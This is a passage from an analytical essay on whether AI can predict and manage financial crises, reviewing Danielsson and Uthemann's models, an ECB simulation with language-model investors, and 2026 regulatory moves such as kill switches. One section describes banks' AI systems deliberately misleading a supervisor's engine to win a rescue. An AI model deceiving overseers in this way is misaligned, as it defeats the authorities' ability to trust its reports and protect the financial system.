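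Researchers also disagree about whether machine learning predicts crises better than simpler models. Bluwstein and colleagues mention work on quarterly data since 1970 in which logistic regression consistently did better, and Bei and Zhu (2026), in *Forecasting Financial Crises with Public Macro-Demographic Indicators*, found that simpler models can match or beat more complex ones. Machine learning has done well on the narrower task of predicting market stress. Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues, in *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*, used it to cut one measure of forecast error by up to 27% in three US markets, and the advantage was greatest three to twelve months ahead.

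Results from simpler methods are just as hard to reconcile with the claim that crises are unpredictable. *Failing Banks* (2025) shows that the past financial condition of US banks strongly predicts waves of failures, including those in systemic crises, in forecasts that use only information from earlier years.

A system that detects financial stress can fail when the shock is of a new kind. In *Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress* (2026), a detector set up on data from 2003–2006 scored 0.818 for 2007–2010 and 0.009 for the Covid shock of 2020. A score that close to zero means the detector almost always ranked calm periods as more dangerous than stressed ones. This was one simple indicator, so the result is weak evidence about richer models. But Fouliard and colleagues also say that their method cannot predict a type of crisis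 that has never happened, such as one that starts with a cyberattack.

The studies suggest that a dangerous build-up of debt is often visible years ahead, while the trigger and path of the crisis are not. Danielsson and Uthemann accept in a footnote that AI can predict crises more precisely, except perhaps unprecedented ones, but conclude that it "will not be very helpful in predicting and preventing crises". That looks too pessimistic about prevention, because an authority can make banks hold more capital without knowing which of them will fail first. But Goodhart's law still applies to these forecasts. No authority was acting on them in the tests, so banks had no reason to disguise the signals.

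### The limits of 2022 and the models of 2026

Daníelsson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people could not easily ask an AI to explain itself, and noted that Go grandmasters debate AlphaZero's moves because the program can't explain them. Language models now give reasons for anything they do, so the problem is knowing whether those reasons are true. Daníelsson said in December 2025 that explanations from leading models were limited but improving, and that an AI's after-the-fact explanations are often wrong.

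Other methods explain a prediction without asking the AI to account for it. Bluwstein and colleagues calculated how much each economic variable contributed to a prediction. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* pairs a neural network with a language model. When the network raises an alert, the indicators that contributed most to it guide a search of the news. In case studies, this pointed to the relevant causes days before the turbulence. An official can use such an explanation, even if it would not satisfy a court.

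The claim that AI can't reason about causes has held up less well. In one of Daníelsson's own examples, the Bank of Canada estimated that a 25% US tariff would reduce GDP by 6%. DeepSeek's AI took 12 seconds to build its own model and estimated 4%, with a range of 1% to 8%. Estimating the effect of a tariff requires some reasoning about cause and effect. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still can't look up how a particular finance minister will behave in a panic.

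The claim about fixed objectives also needs revising. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that mostly explains why they should act in certain ways, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases. An authority could give such a model the same loosely worded mandate it gives its staff. In 2025 Daníelsson still argued that an AI needs clearer objectives than a person does, because it lacks context and makes things up. He may be right about an unprecedented crisis, since a model that follows broad principles in familiar situations may still judge poorly in a new one.

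Danielsson and Uthemann argue that political leaders take over in a severe crisis because only they have the legitimacy to redistribute large sums or set the law aside. An AI that decided for itself whether taxpayers or depositors should bear a loss would lack that legitimacy, even if its judgment were good.

### Whether people do better

Daníelsson and colleagues accept that human regulators can't foresee unknown unknowns either, but consider them "reasonably well equipped to respond". They give reasons for this but don't test it. They chose successes, Schacht and the Swedish central bank, as examples, and a fair comparison would have to include failures. Danielsson and Uthemann are more guarded in their later paper, where they say that humans also struggle with crises and that AI could help them most there.

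People have a poor record of foreseeing crises. The British Academy's eventual reply to the Queen blamed "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people". But people have advantages in responding to a crisis that don't depend on foresight. Ministers can change the law and spend public money, and officials can phone bankers whose reactions aren't in any dataset and ask what they are about to do.

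An AI that works for those officials can use the answers as soon as the officials pass them on. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest a similar arrangement for times of stress, in which humans might set the objectives and AI might then be better at reacting. The comparison that matters for an authority is therefore between officials with and without such help, and neither Danielsson and Uthemann nor the forecasting studies have made it.

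## The 2025 model of faster crises and the advice to regulators

Private firms are adopting AI whatever the authorities decide, so Danielsson and Uthemann also ask how a panic would unfold if AI managed the firms' money. They expect crises to have the same causes but move faster, and think one that once took weeks could take hours or even minutes. A bank's AI that predicts a crisis would sell risky assets, call in loans and cancel credit lines at once, because the first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. If the AI predicts that the shock will be harmless, it would buy what others are selling, and the trouble would end sooner.

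Speed would also keep people from stepping in to stop a panic, as they sometimes have. In 1907 the banker J. P. Morgan persuaded other Wall Street banks to help contain a crisis. An AI might sell everything before its owner could take a call from the head of the Federal Reserve.

The 2024 draft of the crises paper makes this case in words. The 2025 version adds a small mathematical model.

### Run or stay

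Each investor in the model either runs, which pays zero, or stays, which costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. A crisis happens when the share of investors who run reaches θ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the system's resilience. An investor should therefore stay if the chance of avoiding a crisis is above c/b, which is 40% if c is 4 and b is 10.

Each investor has only a private estimate of θ and runs if it falls below some cutoff. An investor at the cutoff has no idea how many others have lower estimates, so any share of investors running, from none to all, seems equally likely. The system survives if that share is below θ, so the investor puts the probability of survival at θ. The investor is indifferent between running and staying when this probability equals c/b, so a crisis occurs whenever θ is below c/b, which is 0.4 in the example.

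Danielsson and Uthemann use this game to study three things AI might change.

AI could make the private estimates more precise, which would leave the threshold at c/b but make runs all-or-nothing. Suppose c/b is 0.4 and each estimate can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. At a resilience of 0.45, 15% of investors run and the system survives. At 0.35, 65% run and it collapses. If the largest error shrinks to 0.01, nobody runs in the first case and everybody runs in the second. Crises are as frequent as before, but the small runs that might have warned the authorities almost disappear.

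AI could also give everyone the same estimate, for instance because firms buy their data and software from the same suppliers. The cutoff argument then fails, because it relied on investors being unsure how their estimates compared with others'. Each investor now does best by doing whatever they expect the others to do, whether that is running or staying. Resilience no longer determines which happens, unless it is very high or very low.

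Finally, AI could get money out faster. Let μ be the share of investors who use AI and always get out in time, and p the chance that a human does. The threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b)[(1−μ)p + μ].

Appendix A of the paper takes this formula from a result by József Sákovics and Jakub Steiner about groups whose actions carry different weights. Here, a slow human carries less weight because a withdrawal that arrives too late puts no pressure on the system. With c/b at 0.4 and p at 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 when nobody uses AI, 0.3 when half do and 0.4 when everyone does. If every level of resilience were equally likely, going from no AI use to full adoption would double the chance of a crisis from 20% to 40%.

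Danielsson and Uthemann assume these parameters rather than estimate them, so the model indicates the direction of the effect but isn't a forecast. The speed result also isn't specific to AI. If humans always got out in time, p would be 1 and the threshold would be 0.4 without any AI. Banking apps have already made depositors more likely to get out in time. By the same formula, an authority without AI could make crises rarer by slowing withdrawals, perhaps with notice periods.

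Only investors make choices in the model, so it does not test the claim that private AI could outwit a regulator's AI.

### Shared models and shared vendors

When many institutions measure and manage risk in the same way, they have the same blind spots. Danielsson and Uthemann call this a risk monoculture. It makes finance more procyclical, because firms that see the same opportunities buy together in a boom and sell together in a bust.

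Computer-driven hedge funds experienced a small version of this in August 2007, when several lost heavily within a few days while the wider stock market was fairly calm. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, whose study Danielsson and Uthemann cite, suspected that one large fund had sold its holdings in a hurry. Other funds, working independently and with no common supplier, had used similar models to choose similar shares, so the sales moved prices against them, and they sold too. Much of the price movement reversed by the end of the week, too late for the funds that had already sold.

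A common supplier could make this worse. In their Systemic Risk Centre note, Danielsson and Uthemann add that even competing vendors may retrain their models at about the same time, so that the models' decisions shift together. The market already appears concentrated. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 69% of all respondents and 76% of financial institutions relied on OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026). The survey does not show how many of them let OpenAI's models handle cash or trading, the figure that would matter in a run.

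The authority might use the same vendor's AI engine as the banks. If the engine underrates some risk, the banks will take too much of it, and the authority's own stress test will pass them. A bank could also test its plans on its copy of the engine to learn roughly what the authority will notice.

### Thirty AI investors in a fund

Researchers can test whether copies of one AI act alike. In *Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank (ECB) working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues put 30 AI investors into a simulated mutual fund with 50 shareholders. Each AI investor could redeem immediately for a payoff of 1 or stay for a return that depended on the strength of the fund's investments. The fund had to sell 1.25 of assets to raise 1 in cash, so every redemption lowered the return for those who stayed. At a strength of 0.7, for example, an investor who stayed would get 1.40 if nobody redeemed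 and about 0.92 if the other 29 did.

In theory, everyone should redeem when strength is below 0.5 and stay when it is above 0.77, and either outcome is possible in between. Anand and colleagues compared Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the collusion studies, with DeepSeek's language model R1. After 500,000 rounds of training, the Q-learning programs all redeemed when strength was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above that. The 30 copies of R1 acted as the theory predicts at the extremes but split in the middle. Some predicted that the others would stay and some didn't, although all had the same instructions.

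Then the researchers added the risk of default, so that the investment paid either in full or not at all, with the same average return. This barely affected the language models. The Q-learning programs kept redeeming up to a fund strength of about 0.85, where staying was the better choice whatever the others did. They learned to avoid staying after a few defaults, and rarely corrected this because they experimented less over time. When each language model instead received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength, the models all reasoned in terms of a cutoff and redeemed about as often as theory predicts.

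These results support the worry about coordinated runs by trial-and-error learners, which are already common in algorithmic trading. They count against the simple version of the monoculture argument, since identical language models given the same information acted differently. This is only partly reassuring, because an authority can't easily plan for a split it can't predict. The experiments used only one language model, from 2025, and all participants moved at the same time, so the effect of speed was not tested.

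### What the authorities should build

Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks and supervisors to have their own AI engines, run by the people responsible for financial stability rather than by the IT department. The engines would learn from public and confidential data, help design rules, and test possible responses to a crisis.

Its most unusual feature would be direct links to the AI of private firms. Today supervisors mostly receive reports and database extracts, which show what a bank holds but little about what it would do. Over an AI-to-AI link, the authority's engine could query many banks' engines about how they would react to a sudden shortage of cash. It would add up the responses, send each engine the effect of the others' combined reaction on the market, and query them again. Several rounds of this would show whether individually sensible reactions add up to a run. The Bank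 of England did something similar with human participants in a 2024 exercise, where firms could change their strategies as the scenario developed.

This proposal partly addresses Danielsson and Uthemann's point that no dataset contains reaction functions, because an engine that makes a bank's decisions can respond to a hypothetical panic today. Its response is useful only if the bank connects the authority to the engine it actually uses and leaves that engine in charge during a real panic.

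The authorities would also keep a record, in effect an AI registry, of which engine each department of a firm uses, who supplied it and how it was trained. In their policy brief, Danielsson and Uthemann single out treasury departments, which manage a bank's cash and would carry out a run. *Ex Machina* strengthens the case for a registry because the type of AI changed the outcome so much.

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest getting around the limits on sharing data with federated learning, in which each authority trains a model on its own computers and shares only the resulting weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. They say that nobody could practically recover the data from the weights. That is too confident, because security researchers have reconstructed training examples from the updates that participants in such schemes exchange. Authorities would need extra protection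 before training on banks' confidential positions.

Few authorities could pay for all this alone, because a high-performing engine costs hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions, according to the September note. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect public-private partnerships like those that already exist for fraud detection, preferably with vendors in the authority's own country. They acknowledge that this brings back the shared-vendor problem. A registry would at least show an authority when it was about to buy the engine that most of its banks use.

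### An engine that firms can game

In the 2024 draft, Danielsson and Uthemann concede that an authority's engine "will not withstand Goodhart's law, giving rise to new avenues for gaming". They expect private institutions to try to mislead it through the links. A bank that wants a rescue could have its AI predict disaster unless the central bank steps in. Banks already tell officials this in almost every crisis.

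Their best reply is that the engine only has to improve on present supervision, which firms also game. An authority can ask several firms the same question and rephrase it, so that each firm has to keep its story consistent. It can also ask about a rule before introducing it, and so get evidence that past data can't contain. This reply seems persuasive for routine supervision, where a bank that exaggerates will stand out. It is weaker in a crisis, when all the banks want the same rescue and have the same reason to exaggerate. The authority would then learn nothing by comparing their answers, particularly if they came from the same vendor's model.

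The reply also depends on the engine remaining an adviser. But the May 2025 brief describes a facility in which an authority's AI tests interventions during a crisis and carries out the best one, either automatically or with a human supervising. That is a macro AI with real power, which Danielsson and Uthemann would almost certainly have rejected in 2022. They now think that waiting for human approval could make a crisis worse, because private AI would act first. If they are right about the speed, an authority has to choose between a response that firms can game and one that comes too late. But nobody has yet observed a crisis that fast, so it is too early to give up human approval for that reason.

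### Triggers that everyone knows

The simpler proposal, which needs no AI, is a liquidity facility that lends automatically once some market indicator crosses a published level. But market participants would know that trigger, and the 2022 paper warned that they could coordinate around the points at which an authority acts.

In the later papers, Danielsson and Uthemann argue that a known trigger for intervention can prevent coordination on a crash. If the central bank is certain to step in after prices fall by a given amount, strategies that need a larger fall cannot be profitable. Ideally, the promise alone keeps investors calm and the central bank never has to lend. Deposit insurance works similarly. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which tested seven language models in simulated bank runs and other coordination problems, offers some indirect support. Groups of models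 stabilised when enough of them committed early, before the trouble became self-reinforcing, and a credible promise from a central bank might encourage that.

Both claims about triggers can be true, because the effect depends on what the trigger does. A trading halt stops investors from selling, which gives them a reason to sell just before it, whereas a lending facility makes cash available, so they have less need to hurry. Even with a lending facility, traders could deliberately push prices down to the trigger if they expected to profit from the rebound. Danielsson and Uthemann's argument rules out crashes beyond the trigger, but it doesn't rule out a fall to that point.

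The larger problem is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears part of the loss. Suppose everyone in the run-or-stay game uses AI, so the threshold is 0.4, and a facility can replace the money of up to 10% of investors. A crisis then happens only when resilience is below 0.3. But if banks respond by holding less cash, and resilience falls by 0.1, crises are as likely as before and the central bank has taken on some of the risk.

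Danielsson and Uthemann suggest collateral and haircuts as safeguards. A haircut means the central bank lends less than the collateral is worth, for example 80 against bonds worth 100. This protects the central bank and makes the facility less attractive, though too large a haircut would fail to stop the run. A price trigger responds the same way to a panic and a justified fall, so Brunnermeier's fear of engineered rescues applies here. An authority could limit the damage by making only the first few hours of lending automatic and leaving any extension to officials.

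### What the authorities were doing by 2026

Danielsson and Uthemann describe an arms race in which private firms spend several orders of magnitude more on AI than the authorities. The Cambridge survey, which ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and included 130 central banks and regulators, also found a gap in adoption. FStech's *Regulators lag behind FSIs in AI adoption, report finds* puts 40% of financial firms in the two most advanced stages of adoption, and PYMNTS puts about two in ten authorities there. The comparison is rough because respondents rated themselves. It also measures how widely organisations use AI, not whether a supervisor could keep up with a bank's trading engine. The monitoring figures are more worrying for anyone who wants a registry, because only 24% of authorities collected data on the industry's use of AI and 43% had no plans to start within two years.

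The scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, also wrote of an arms race in December 2025. In a report also called *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) nevertheless thought existing tools would probably be enough if authorities recalibrated them. They proposed adjusting capital and liquidity requirements, reviewing whether central banks could lend fast enough, and making AI providers bear some of the risk. They would prefer supervisors to build their own AI infrastructure, whereas Danielsson and Uthemann expect most supervisors to depend on vendors. One case they mention weakens the arms-race argument, because authorities never matched the technology of high-frequency traders and this had no apparent systemic consequences. They expect AI to be different because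 firms will use it much more widely.

Central banks have begun with research and advisory tools. ECB researchers have built an indicator that uses AI to read millions of news reports and assess which events might set off a crisis, as the Cyprus Mail reported in *AI could strengthen financial stability monitoring* (2026). The Bank of England told a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that it was running simulations and scenarios focused on herding by AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

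Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in June. In her speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she asked whether markets need new circuit breakers for AI agents. FStech reported in *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* that the Bank was considering market-wide circuit breakers or "kill switches" that could halt trading if faulty AI threatened stability. Breeden also thought it unrealistic to expect a human to approve everything an agent does.

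Anand and colleagues favour circuit breakers too, because they work whatever type of AI is trading. Danielsson and Uthemann are wary of switching off individual AI systems, which could leave trades half finished and set off reactions in other systems, but they regard market-wide halts as well established. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research in which prices became much more volatile as they approached a circuit breaker's threshold, which made a halt more likely. They also warn that a badly designed halt could drive trading to other countries. A halt in share trading would not stop a bank's AI from calling in loans or withdrawing deposits, which is how Danielsson and Uthemann expect much of an AI crisis to spread.
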